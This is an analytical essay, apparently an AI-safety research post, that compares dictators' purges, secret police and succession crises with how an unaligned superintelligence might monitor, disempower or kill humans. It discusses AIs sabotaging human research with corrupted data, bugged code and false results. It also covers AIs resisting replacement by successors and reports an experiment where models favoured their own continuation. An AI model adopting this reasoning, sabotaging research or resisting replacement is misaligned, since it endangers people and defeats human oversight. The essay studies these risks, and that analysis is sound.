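The model is about subordinates, so it would apply to an AI mainly while people still worked for it. The newcomers would then be machines. If they were cheaper and more dependable than the human workers, years of faithful service would not protect those workers.

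Better detection doesn't necessarily help a ruler identify the people he wants to remove. In *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath model an autocrat who can easily detect theft by his officials. In their model, nobody steals during the campaign, and the purge always leaves a larger share of corrupt officials than before. An official who would steal next year looks like an honest one while both know they are being watched. An AI that monitored people closely would likewise learn what they did under observation, which is poor evidence of what they would do if the monitoring failed.

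### What secret police did when they knew more

Dictatorships differ widely in how many people they kill. Brazil's military government killed about 18 people a year, while Argentina's killed about 1,280. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, in *Dictators and their Secret Police* (2016), traces much of this variation to how dictators organise their security forces.

A dictator who mainly fears a coup divides his security forces into competing agencies and recruits from a narrow social group, so that no single chief can overthrow him. Such agencies are bad at gathering information about the population, and their officers have reasons to escalate violence. A dictator who mainly fears a popular revolt does better with one agency that recruits widely, because it knows more about the population and can stop opponents early, often through surveillance and intimidation instead of killing.

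Greitens studied Taiwan, the Philippines and South Korea. Taiwan's rulers finished combining their security agencies in 1955, and *Dictators and their Secret Police* dates the drop in state violence to about the same time. Violence then stayed low until martial law ended. Greitens told the Weatherhead East Asian Institute that violence rose steadily in the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, who had several overlapping agencies and nobody coordinating them.

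She also calculated how many people each member of the security forces had to watch. Taiwan had one member for every 132 people and the Philippines one for every 1,120, while Saddam Hussein's Iraq had one for every 5,090. But North Korea has one for every 40 people, counting informants, and its government is among the most brutal in the world, so knowing a lot about a population does not stop a ruler from killing.

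The Taiwanese reforms gave officers better information and also left them with less to gain from violence, so we can't tell from such cases how much the information alone reduced killings. An AI with no human enforcers would not have to divide its security forces to prevent a coup. It could collect all its intelligence in one place without creating a spy chief who might use it against the AI.

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, looked more directly at information. During Syria's civil war, the government controlled the country's internet and could cut it off by region. Gohdes classified more than 60,000 records of killings by government forces between 2013 and 2015 as targeted at particular people or indiscriminate. The government carried out more targeted killings where people had more internet access, and its violence was more indiscriminate where access was limited. Gohdes argues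 that the government used people's messages to identify its opponents, and lost this source when it cut the connection.

This is good evidence that information makes violence more selective, but it doesn't show that fewer people die. Gohdes's *Repression in the Digital Age* (2024) links nationwide internet shutdowns with more repression around the world. But a government might shut down the internet because it is about to attack, in which case its ignorance would result from the decision to use violence rather than cause it.

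### More arrests in China, fewer in East Germany

Two studies that count political prisoners reached opposite conclusions about surveillance.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied the Golden Shield, a Chinese police programme that combined population databases, internet monitoring and, later, street cameras. Police installed it at different times in different places, so Xu could compare how counties changed with and without it. By 2005, police had finished the first phase in about 40 of China's roughly 320 prefectures. Counties in those prefectures then spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the estimation method.

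For the second phase, Xu used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. About 660 counties and districts received camera systems early, and police there detained roughly 0.1 more activists per county each year, against an average of 0.13, so detentions nearly doubled. The result held when Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest, were excluded.

Xu's explanation is that a dictator who can't identify committed opponents has to buy off everyone else, for example with welfare and hospitals, so that the opponents find few allies. Once he can identify the opponents, arresting them costs less. Welfare and farm spending did grow more slowly in the counties with the new systems, and the shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security. So surveillance also made life worse for people the police never arrested.

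By 2017, police were making similar numbers of political arrests in counties with and without early camera systems. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already caught most of the activists or because the activists had learned to hide.

Steinert studied East Germany in the 1980s, when the Stasi, its secret police, had one informant for every 89 citizens. He compared how many informants each county had with how many people its courts imprisoned for political reasons the following year. Going from few informants to many was associated with about five fewer political imprisonments on average, even though the Stasi tended to send informants where it expected the most dissent. He found the same pattern when he counted informants per monitored person.

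The Stasi also seems to have replaced some imprisonment with secret harassment. Its agents spread rumours about dissidents, broke up their marriages and ruined their careers, and several victims killed themselves. Counties with more informants had more recorded operations of this kind, although this result was statistically weaker. Judging by prison statistics alone would therefore exaggerate how much better off people were.

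Steinert proposes that rulers differ in which mistake they would rather make. A ruler who wants to save money and effort would rather miss some opponents than punish harmless people, while a ruler who wants total control would rather punish harmless people than miss an opponent. More information leads the economical ruler to find more targets and the controlling ruler to release more suspects.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are plotting against a ruler, and he has a test that flags 90 percent of the plotters but also 10 percent of the innocent. It flags 90 plotters and 990 innocent people, so a flagged person has about an 8 percent chance of being a plotter, and an unflagged person has about a 0.11 percent chance. The number of people he removes depends on how much risk he will accept from each person.

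| The ruler removes anyone whose chance of plotting exceeds | With no information | With the test | With perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1,080 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 1,080 | 100 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

The top row shows the economical ruler, who removes nobody until he has the test. The middle row resembles Steinert's account of East Germany, where each improvement in information spares people. Most rulers would find the test very useful, but it changes nothing in the bottom row because even the people it clears seem too dangerous to that ruler.

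An unaligned superintelligence could easily belong in the bottom row. In the inequality *C* < *p* × *L* from the beginning of the comparison, it would have a great deal to lose (*L*) and might lose very little by removing any one person (*C*). Better surveillance would then save lives only if it were extremely good.

Neither study counted killings. Their results suggest how information changes whom a ruler targets, but a government that detains more activists will not necessarily execute more people. Xu thinks digital surveillance probably makes large-scale violence less common, because police can act before a protest begins.

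### What an AI would have to detect

A dictator needs to know what people think because their cooperation keeps him in power. If enough of them change sides at once, as in Kuran's example, his government can fall within days. Public hatred and street protests would not threaten an AI that ran its own machines. Strikes would matter only earlier, while it still depended on human workers.

A superintelligence would need to detect work on a rival AI, which is easier to observe than an opinion because the builders need chips, electricity and skilled people. Building a rival also takes longer than a coup. The head of Niger's presidential guard took two days to respond to his planned dismissal, whereas training a large AI model usually takes weeks or months, after years of research and data centre construction. An AI that could stop such a project at any point would not have to predict who was likely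 to start one.

Better surveillance removes some of the reason for purging people on suspicion. A dictator can't wait for a general to show disloyalty, because by then the general may already have tanks outside the palace. A superintelligence could leave an engineer alone for years and act only if the engineer began collecting chips.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution with unchallenged economic and military power would need few resources for this kind of monitoring if it used AI for all its work. It could make loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and it would only have to watch people closely enough to prevent a few things, such as building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution of similar strength. The paper assumes AI of roughly human ability, so a superintelligence should find the task easier.

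However, much depends on the assumptions that the AI's power is unchallenged and its watchers are loyal. An AI that had only recently become dominant might have too little computing power to watch billions of people, and could not inspect a laboratory in a country that still resisted it. An AI that could not fully control its sub-agents would have to worry that one might ignore or help a rival project.

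People could try to hide such a project by splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Chips that train a language model can also forecast the weather, and a mathematician working on more efficient algorithms needs little more than a notebook. If the AI could not tell dangerous research from other research, it would be left with broad categories such as "people who understand machine learning", much as Yezhov's officers relied on categories such as "people with links to Poland".

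### How reliable the monitoring would have to be

Monitoring that stops almost every attempt can still fail often if there are many attempts. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to build a rival AI, and the superintelligence has the same independent chance of stopping each one.

| Chance of stopping each attempt | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds in a year |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 63% |
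| 99.99% | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 1.0% |
| 99.9999% | 0.1% |

In the top row, each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of getting through. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so at least one succeeds in about 63 percent of years. To bring this down to 0.1 percent, the AI can miss only one attempt in a million. Even that yearly risk would add up over a long enough period.

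No police force has come near such a rate. But an AI would have more than one chance to notice each attempt. Even if it had only a 10 percent chance of detecting a 100-day project on any given day, the project would stay hidden to the end about once in 38,000 tries. With 1,000 attempts a year, the chance that at least one would stay hidden is 2.6 percent.

The number of attempts would also fall if people expected the AI to catch them. Few investors would pay for 8,000 chips they expected to lose within a week. And 1,000 attempts a year is already a high figure if each needs a large data centre.

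The assumption of independence could mislead in either direction. The 10 percent chances on successive days might not be independent, because a project that had found a good hiding place would probably stay hidden. The same flaw in the monitoring might also hide separate projects. If every failure in the top row of the table came from a single flaw that appeared in one year out of 1,000, the yearly chance of at least one success would be 0.1 percent instead of 63 percent, but all 1,000 attempts would get through in that year.

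### The falling cost of building a rival AI

Monitoring is easiest when a rival AI needs a lot of hardware. Training a large recent model might take 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so training such a model within a year would take about 8,000 chips. These would use as much electricity as a small town, which both a utility company and a superintelligence would notice.

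The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling as researchers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If this continued for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 1.3 × 10²², which one H100 chip could do in about a year.

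This extrapolation assumes that the recent rate will continue, which it may not. The rate depends on thousands of researchers who can test ideas on enormous numbers of chips, and some of their improvements may work only in large systems. An AI that controlled most of the world's chips would therefore prevent large training runs and probably also slow the discovery of methods that would make small ones sufficient. Any given ability must also require some minimum amount of computation, although nobody knows how much.

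Today's models are also not superintelligent, and a rival would have to be. Suppose building the first superintelligence takes 10³⁰ operations, and the number needed falls sixfold each year. After five years, building another would still take about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would require a large data centre. It would take roughly ten years for the number to fall near 10²², and by then the first AI might have improved so much that a rival with its original abilities could no longer threaten it.

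The falling cost matters most if a rival that starts late and small can overcome a large lead. The AI would then have to watch every powerful computer instead of a few hundred buildings. If the hardware needed to build a rival fell from 8,000 chips to one, the potential rivals would grow from large companies and governments to include any skilled programmer, so an AI that removed only the people capable of building a rival would have many more people to remove.

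People who had kept a copy of an advanced model could run it without training a new one. This would take far less hardware than training it did, and monitoring of training runs would not detect it.

### Whether a small remaining risk is a reason to kill

Christiano estimates that an advanced civilisation could bring the danger from humanity below one in a billion for a tiny share of its resources, which implies that an AI would gain almost nothing by killing people. Soares thinks that removing humanity would be easier than monitoring it well enough, and monitoring would always leave some risk. Both could be right about the same system, since even a tiny gain would be a reason to kill if the AI lost nothing by doing so.

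If good monitoring leaves people a one in a billion chance of defeating an AI, the AI would give up at most a billionth of everything it controls to remove them. An AI that valued their survival more than that, because it cared about them or found them useful, would leave them alive. Better monitoring therefore protects people by reducing how much an AI has to value them before it spares them, but it can't protect them from an AI that neither cares about them nor finds them useful.

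Killing people would also be risky. An attempt to kill billions might provoke the resistance it was meant to prevent, or turn unreliable sub-agents against the AI. If the attempt had even a one-in-a-million chance of ending in the AI's defeat, it would be as dangerous as living for 1,000 years with a yearly risk of one in a billion. An AI with nearly perfect monitoring would have no urgent reason to take that chance.

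Monitoring that could find a hidden AI project could also find people organising to resist a purge, so it would make both sparing people and killing them safer for the AI. A dictator's secret police likewise make both options safer for him. North Korea's government, for example, has used its knowledge of the population to make resistance almost impossible, but it has not become any gentler.

Christiano's view seems stronger for a superintelligence that has already won, controls the supply of chips and has even a faint preference for keeping people alive. Such a system could wait for evidence and would rarely need to act on suspicion. Soares's view fits better if the AI is completely indifferent to whether people live, or if one person with an ordinary computer could build a serious rival, which would make near-perfect monitoring much harder.

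An AI with good but imperfect monitoring would also have options between merely watching everyone and killing everyone. If it had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each attempt, reducing the number of attempts from 1,000 a year to 10 would lower the yearly risk of at least one succeeding from 63 percent to 1 percent. Making its monitoring a hundred times more reliable would lower the risk by about as much. The AI could reduce attempts by killing the few people most able to build a rival, which would resemble a dictator's purge more closely than killing all of humanity would, or by confiscating the hardware they needed.

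## No ageing ruler and no heir: what the absence of a succession crisis changes

A dictator who survives every plot still grows old, and the people around him plan for his death. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe, who was 93 and had led Zimbabwe for 37 years, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa. Mnangagwa had been a likely successor, and his dismissal seemed to clear the way for Mugabe's wife to succeed him. The army took control about a week later, and before the end of the month Mugabe had resigned and Mnangagwa was president.

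In *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, Myron Rush wrote that a succession crisis is the one certainty in any personal dictatorship, and that it influences the dictator's rule long before it arrives. A superintelligence would not age, so it might never face such a crisis or have an heir to fear. But it would have a much longer future to protect, which could make it less willing to tolerate small dangers.

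### Why a dictator needs an heir and fears one

A dictator's supporters stay loyal because they expect him to go on rewarding them. He can't reward anyone after his death, so as he ages they pay more attention to whoever might come next. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability* that if nobody knows who will succeed him, each of them has to prepare for a fight. The losers may go to prison or die, so seizing power early can look safer than waiting for somebody else to do it.

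Naming an heir gives a ruler's supporters someone to rally around, but it creates what the political scientist John Herz called the crown-prince problem. The heir has a motive to remove the ruler, because he would take over, and he gains the means as officials who expect him to rule start doing what he wants. Mao Zedong turned against two chosen successors. Liu Shaoqi died in custody in 1969, and Lin Biao died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing China after an alleged coup plot. But *The Prince--or Better No Prince?*, which models the choice mathematically, finds that an heir may also protect the ruler against other challengers.

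The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that the safest heir is much younger than the ruler. If a king is 50 and his son is 25, the son can wait, because he will probably still have decades on the throne. A brother of 48 may never rule unless he removes the king. Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, automatically picks a young heir, and everyone knows in advance who it is.

### What happened to 961 European monarchs

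Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if opponents inside the country murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects the monarch | Next brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
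| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Kings may have adopted primogeniture only once they were strong, in which case their strength would explain both the rule and their safety. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also compared the risk within states before and after they changed their succession rule. After allowing for parliaments, religion and earlier unrest, they found that a monarch's risk of deposition was 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election in the same state. Inheritance by brothers was the most dangerous rule, with a risk at least 2.6 times as high as under election. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with an heir of about his own age.

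Their method may somewhat exaggerate the benefit of primogeniture. They counted a succession law only if it led to at least one orderly handover after which the new monarch kept the throne for a year, so laws that failed immediately are missing. But the results were similar when they counted long-standing custom instead of law. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes a later study of 27 monarchies, in which primogeniture was also associated with fewer civil wars when the throne changed hands.

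Primogeniture made the heir predictable, but the eldest son could be a child or incompetent. At first, it made a monarch more likely to lose his throne to a foreign enemy. Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that this disadvantage took 200 to 300 years to turn into an advantage.

### How an AI could avoid death and drifting goals

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (Forethought), argues that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would have to survive accidents, keep its data intact, and prevent its goals from changing as it learned.

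Surviving accidents is the easiest part. An AI can store copies of itself in many places, so a fire or an assassin that destroys one copy does little harm. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Error correction protects the data. The simplest method is to store each digit several times and use whichever value appears most often. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted before the next check, the chance that the majority of three copies is wrong is about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent, and with eleven it is less than one in a billion. Other methods get similar results with less storage.

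Keeping goals fixed is harder, because an AI can't act competently without learning new facts. Its goals might be mixed up with its other knowledge, as people's are, so learning could change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that before an important decision the institution could start fresh copies of its original AI, which have had no chance to drift. It could brief each copy differently and follow the majority. It could often reset systems doing routine work to a state it had already tested. If it feared change enough, it could also stop research in philosophy and technology altogether.

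Their argument assumes that someone has learned how to give AI systems the intended goals, and that the institution has unchallenged economic and military power. They leave aside whether a stable institution would be possible after an AI takeover. An AI that had taken over would already have goals of its own, and copying itself would copy those goals, even if it did not understand how it stored them. But it would need a way to test or understand its copies to notice that their goals had drifted. A majority vote among the copies would not correct a flaw they all share.

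Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by ceasing to change. They think it more likely than not that stability could last for trillions of years, unless an alien civilisation interferes.

### Who is safer when the ruler never dies

A ruler who never dies gains nothing by killing people to settle the succession. A superintelligence would have no rival claimants like Mehmed III's brothers, unless its own copies developed separate goals. Ageing dictators also sometimes remove generals and ministers who might not accept a favoured son as the next ruler, and a superintelligence would have no reason to do this.

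The lack of a succession crisis therefore makes killing less likely, but it protects very few people, because the victims of succession struggles are mostly relatives, ministers and generals. An AI might fear a chip engineer for reasons unrelated to succession, so the engineer would be no safer.

Agelessness also removes a reason for the AI's opponents to be patient. In Tullock's argument, the king's son waits because the throne will eventually be free. Nobody could expect to outlive a superintelligence, so anyone who wanted it gone would have to act or give up, like the king's 48-year-old brother. This would make people more dangerous to the AI while they still had a real chance of defeating it.

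People living under a cruel dictator can hope to outlive him. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The victims of an AI that kept its goals for thousands of years could not hope to live to see such a change.

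An AI would not necessarily keep power that long, however, because it could still lose to a rival even if it did not age. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age, presumably because most would lose power in some other way.

### Small dangers over a long reign

A very small yearly risk becomes serious if it never goes away. Suppose an AI faces 1,000 attempts a year to build a rival, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1 percent in a single year. Over *n* years it is about 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 2 percent over 20 years and 63 percent over 1,000.

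| Yearly chance of overthrow | Over 20 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.000002% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Human rulers have lived with much larger risks. According to Manuel Eisner's figures, cited by Kokkonen and Sundell, European rulers were murdered at a rate of 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. At the later rate, a king who reigned for 20 years had about a 4 percent chance of being murdered. Over a reign of 1,000 years, the chance would have been 85 percent.

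How much an AI would do to remove a small risk depends on how much it values the distant future. Let *δ* again be the weight it gives next year relative to this year, and suppose it receives an income of 1 every year until someone overthrows it. Its future is worth 1/(1 − *δ*) if it is safe, and 1/(1 − *δ*(1 − *r*)) if it faces a constant yearly risk *r* of being overthrown. The difference is the most it would give up to remove the risk. The figures below use *r* = 0.1 percent.

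| *δ* | Share of its income the AI would give up to end the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

If people supplied 20 percent of the AI's income and nothing could replace their work, an AI with a *δ* of 0.99 would rather keep them and accept the risk. A more patient AI, with a *δ* of 0.999, would rather lose their work than accept that risk. Greater patience is therefore worse for people here, unlike in Thompson's model.

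The calculation changes if the danger shrinks over time. Suppose the yearly risk of an overthrow starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year as the AI improves its defences. The chance that anyone overthrows the AI is then about 9.5 percent, however long it rules. For an extremely patient AI, almost all of the future lies after the danger has passed, so leaving people alone lowers the expected value of that future by about 9.5 percent. If people permanently supply more than 9.5 percent of its income, the AI does better to keep them. If the risk never falls, someone will eventually overthrow the AI, and an extremely patient AI would not keep people for any contribution short of its whole income.

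So an AI's encompassing interest in people outweighs its wish to remove potential rivals if the danger they pose fades and people still do valuable work that machines can't replace. Otherwise, the wish to remove rivals is stronger. There is reason to expect the danger to fade. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use those decades to prepare for centuries. But if building a rival AI keeps getting easier, the danger could persist despite better defences.

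An AI that expected to lose power soon would have little reason to invest in the future, however long it could live. Kokkonen and Sundell recall Olson's argument that a ruler who can't trust his supporters has little reason to invest in his country's future. With a *δ* of 0.99 and a 35 percent yearly chance of losing power whatever it did, the AI would value next year's income at about 0.64 of this year's (0.99 × 0.65). In the earlier taxation example, the weight had to be at least 0.67 for taxing to beat plundering, so the AI would plunder people even though it never aged.

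An AI with a long horizon can also more easily wait before attempting a purge. Suppose an attempt today would have a 5 percent chance of ending in the AI's defeat, but an attempt in ten years would have a 1 percent chance. If waiting carries a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the delay adds about 1 percentage point of danger and removes 4. An 80-year-old dictator might not live another ten years. A long horizon can therefore give an AI a stronger reason to remove people and still lead it to act later.

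An AI's goal determines how patient it is. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, someone who always wants more resources and values the future as much as the present would mainly care about how the resources of space are used, which makes long-term stability "a critical purchase". Even a goal that the AI could finish next week may not give it a short horizon. Salib imagines an AI whose only task is to dust one room, and which keeps using resources to recheck its work in case it made a mistake.

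### A successor system as a crown prince

So far the AI has had no heir, but it might create one by building a more capable successor. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav define the successor alignment problem as the problem an AI must solve to build more capable systems that share its goals. An AI that failed to solve it could create the equivalent of a crown prince who is stronger than the ruler from the first day. The successor would also have no reason to wait to inherit power, because the older AI would never die.

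Salib thinks an AI might refuse to build such a successor, for the same reasons that people fear superintelligence. He imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips. During training it got its rewards by bending metal, so it came to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a stronger AI with the same rewards, but the new AI discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The new AI is an improvement by the standard of the training, but a disaster for the first AI, which values bending, because it will use up all the metal.

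Researchers have seen milder versions of this. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world where chests outnumbered keys. When it was moved to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although the spare keys were worthless. It had learned to value something that had only coincided with its rewards.

Whether an AI would pause before building a more capable system depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: understanding the danger, building the system, and making the system share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted in 2024 that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability if AIs could influence it.

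Yudkowsky and Soares expect the opposite. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another online supplement to their book, they argue that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. They add that an AI might on reflection prefer different goals, and so might not always see a change of goals as a loss.

An AI could also try to avoid the danger by changing itself instead of building a successor. Salib replies that this carries the same risk, since an AI whose goals had shifted would want to keep the new ones. Some improvements look safer, such as running more copies or using faster chips. But many copies working together may behave in ways none of them intended, and an AI that tried to build its own chip factory would probably attract attention.

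### Whether an AI could solve the problem for itself

The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that an AI could proceed in small steps. Each system would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, which would then align the next. AIs might also be able to interpret another AI's mind more easily than people can, because the two AIs might think in similar ways.

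Small steps make each handover easier, but errors can add up. If every generation independently had a 99 percent chance of passing on its goals intact, those goals would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. An AI could keep its original version and use it to check later ones, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose for controlling drift. The check becomes less reliable as the gap in capability grows, because the original may not understand what a much more capable system is doing. They suggest using many fast copies of the weaker system to check one that is only slightly stronger.

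Even if most AIs saw the danger of building a successor and refused, one might not. A commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025) imagines 100 AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build a successor that would not advance their goals. The last one builds it, because it doesn't care or wrongly thinks the successor will share its goals. Salib believes AIs might be able to prevent this, because there would be few of them at first and they could show each other their code to prove what they intended to do, though that would work only if they could understand the code.

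Current models show little of the caution Salib predicts. Hao and Ho (2026) observe in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* that models already generate training data for their successors and help to evaluate them. Hao and Ho also tested whether a model's idea of itself affects how it treats a successor. They trained five models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the file of numbers that makes up the model, the running process, the model's family, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions.

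Each model then considered a scenario in which it had developed a much more capable successor and was about to retire. It could train the successor to be its own continuation, to take orders from the old model first, or to follow the human operator whose instructions the old model had been following. Models without the special training chose the operator 96 percent of the time. Those trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose their own continuation 43 to 48 percent of the time. Those trained to identify with their file or running process, which a successor can't preserve, chose continuation 10 or 11 percent of the time.

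In a different scenario, the models had to choose whether their successor would keep their preferences or get others, and following the operator was not an option. Even the models without special training chose to pass on their own preferences in 98 percent of cases.

These were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model had the chance to refuse to build a successor, so they don't test Salib's prediction directly. But the results suggest that training a model on 1,200 short dialogues about identity can change whether it treats its successor as a continuation of itself. An AI that saw its successor that way would have much less reason to resist being replaced.

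### What people could build in the meantime

If an AI refused to build a successor, its own abilities would grow slowly while people kept working on better systems. In the terms of Sudduth's model, people's later chance of defeating it (*p*₂) would rise, and so would its reason to act against them. Similarly, a state that adopted primogeniture avoided the threat from ambitious brothers but at first became more exposed to foreign enemies.

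This situation could arise even after a takeover. KvmanThinking suggests that an AI may find it easier to seize power than to improve itself without changing its goals, so it could win control before it knew how to make a successor that shared them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a dominant institution relying on less advanced but more stable AI might have to stop anyone else from developing more advanced systems.

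Salib suggests that cautious AIs might interfere with human research for the same reason. They could corrupt data, add errors to code, damage hardware or produce false results that lead researchers to dead ends. They would also have a motive that people lack, since companies stop running old models when better ones arrive. All of these methods would disrupt the research but leave the researchers alive. An AI of roughly human ability would also probably still depend on people, so killing them on a large scale would be suicidal.

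People and such an AI would both want to prevent a superintelligence that neither could control, so they might cooperate to stop one. But the AI would have just as much to fear from a superintelligence that served people faithfully, so it would also want to stop the systems that people would most want to build.

If the AI solved the successor alignment problem, it could improve quickly and widen its lead, which would remove much of the reason for a purge. The dangerous time would be before then, when it might want to delay human research for a few years. However, an AI that had improved itself this far could probably also build machines to replace human workers, so people would lose the protection their work had given them.

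People may help it to reach that point. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies expect AI to do the work of making self-improving AI safe. The AIs doing this work would learn how to give a successor chosen goals, and a misaligned one could use the same methods to pass on its own goals. Salib hopes that people will solve alignment first, while AIs are still holding back from improving themselves.

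An AI might also wrongly believe it had solved the problem. The successor could then displace it, and people would face a new ruler with unknown goals. Any agreement the first AI had made to leave people alone would probably not bind its successor. Knowing this in advance, people would be less willing to give up their own AI research in return for such a promise.

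## Killing people or taking away their means to resist

Stalin removed Leon Trotsky in stages. Trotsky had led the Red Army in the Russian civil war, but between 1925 and 1927 he lost his command, his seat on the Politburo and his party membership. Stalin then banished him to Kazakhstan and, in 1929, deported him to Turkey. From abroad, Trotsky wrote books and articles against Stalin and founded an international movement of communists who rejected him. In 1940 a Soviet agent killed him in Mexico.

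A superintelligence that wanted to stop people from building a rival AI could also take away their means to challenge it without killing them. For example, it might confiscate advanced chips, ban AI research, or confine the people able to do that research. Any of these would satisfy the motive for a purge by lowering people's later chance of defeating the superintelligence.

### What dictators do with the people they purge

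Some dictators rarely even dismiss anyone. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of his security police between 1994 and 2020. Baturo and Olar report that seven moved to other posts, such as jobs in embassies and state companies, and the eighth retired.

Most people whom dictators purge survive for at least a few years. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) followed 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta, between 1922 and 2020. Dictators purged 91 of them. The table shows the harshest punishment each of the 91 received within three years, and separates founding members, who belonged to the ruling body when the regime began, from those who joined later.

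| Harshest punishment | Founding members | Later members | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or house arrest | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| None beyond removal | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Execution | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Exile | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total purged | 46 of 145 | 45 of 427 | 91 of 572 |

Dictators purged founding members three times as often as later ones. Goldring and Matthews explain that founders are more dangerous because they bargained for their posts when the dictator needed them, filled their ministries with their own followers, and know one another from seizing power together. Yet dictators executed only 2 of the 46 founders they purged, compared with 20 of the 45 later members they purged.

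Goldring and Matthews argue in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* that killing a founder may provoke his allies, while leaving him free lets him plot. Prison avoids both dangers, because it cuts a rival off from his followers without making him a martyr. President Agostinho Neto of Angola expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, but did not imprison him. Alves attempted a coup in 1977, during which his men killed seven senior hostages, and Neto then had him executed. In Equatorial Guinea, an international commission estimated that ten of Francisco Macías's first twelve ministers were murdered on his orders. Macías's nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared being next and overthrew him in 1979. Goldring and Matthews advise observers of dictatorships to keep watching purged officials who are not imprisoned, since they may return.

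The numbers are small, and Goldring and Matthews did not choose the 16 ruling bodies at random. The three-year limit also leaves out some killings, because a dictator can spare a rival at first and kill him once there is no longer a reason to spare him. Grigory Zinoviev, who led the Soviet Union alongside Stalin in its early years, lost his Politburo seat in 1926, and Stalin had him shot in 1936, too late to be counted in the table.

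If Goldring and Matthews are right, dictators often spare dangerous rivals because they fear the rivals' friends. People who join the regime later have fewer such friends. Dictators executed them more often but also let more of them go unpunished, possibly because a ruler with little to fear was free to do either. People under an AI with no human insiders would be in a similar position, since nobody inside the regime could avenge them, but the AI might also have no need to punish them.

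### Followers, knowledge and a claim to rule

A purged rival left alive may keep followers, knowledge and a claim to rule. Each of these can make a dictator prefer him dead, but they do not apply equally to people living under an AI.

A claim to rule matters most in a monarchy. Mehmed III could have taken away his brothers' money and guards, but they would still have been the previous sultan's sons, and a rebel army could have put any of them on the throne. People would have no such claim over machines that an AI had built for itself, but they might have one over systems that people had trained to obey them. In the experiment by Hao and Ho, models without special training nearly always favored a successor that would follow the human operator. But an AI could remove that claim by retraining the systems, whereas a sultan could not take away a claim his brothers had by birth.

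As long as people can still defeat an AI, it has to consider how they will react to its killings. If it killed a well-known scientist, others might join the resistance, just as Macías's murders turned his nephew against him. A dictator can never eliminate this danger by killing, because he needs subjects and any of them might want revenge. An AI that killed everyone at once would leave nobody to take revenge, so the fear of making martyrs would deter it more from killing some people than from killing everyone.

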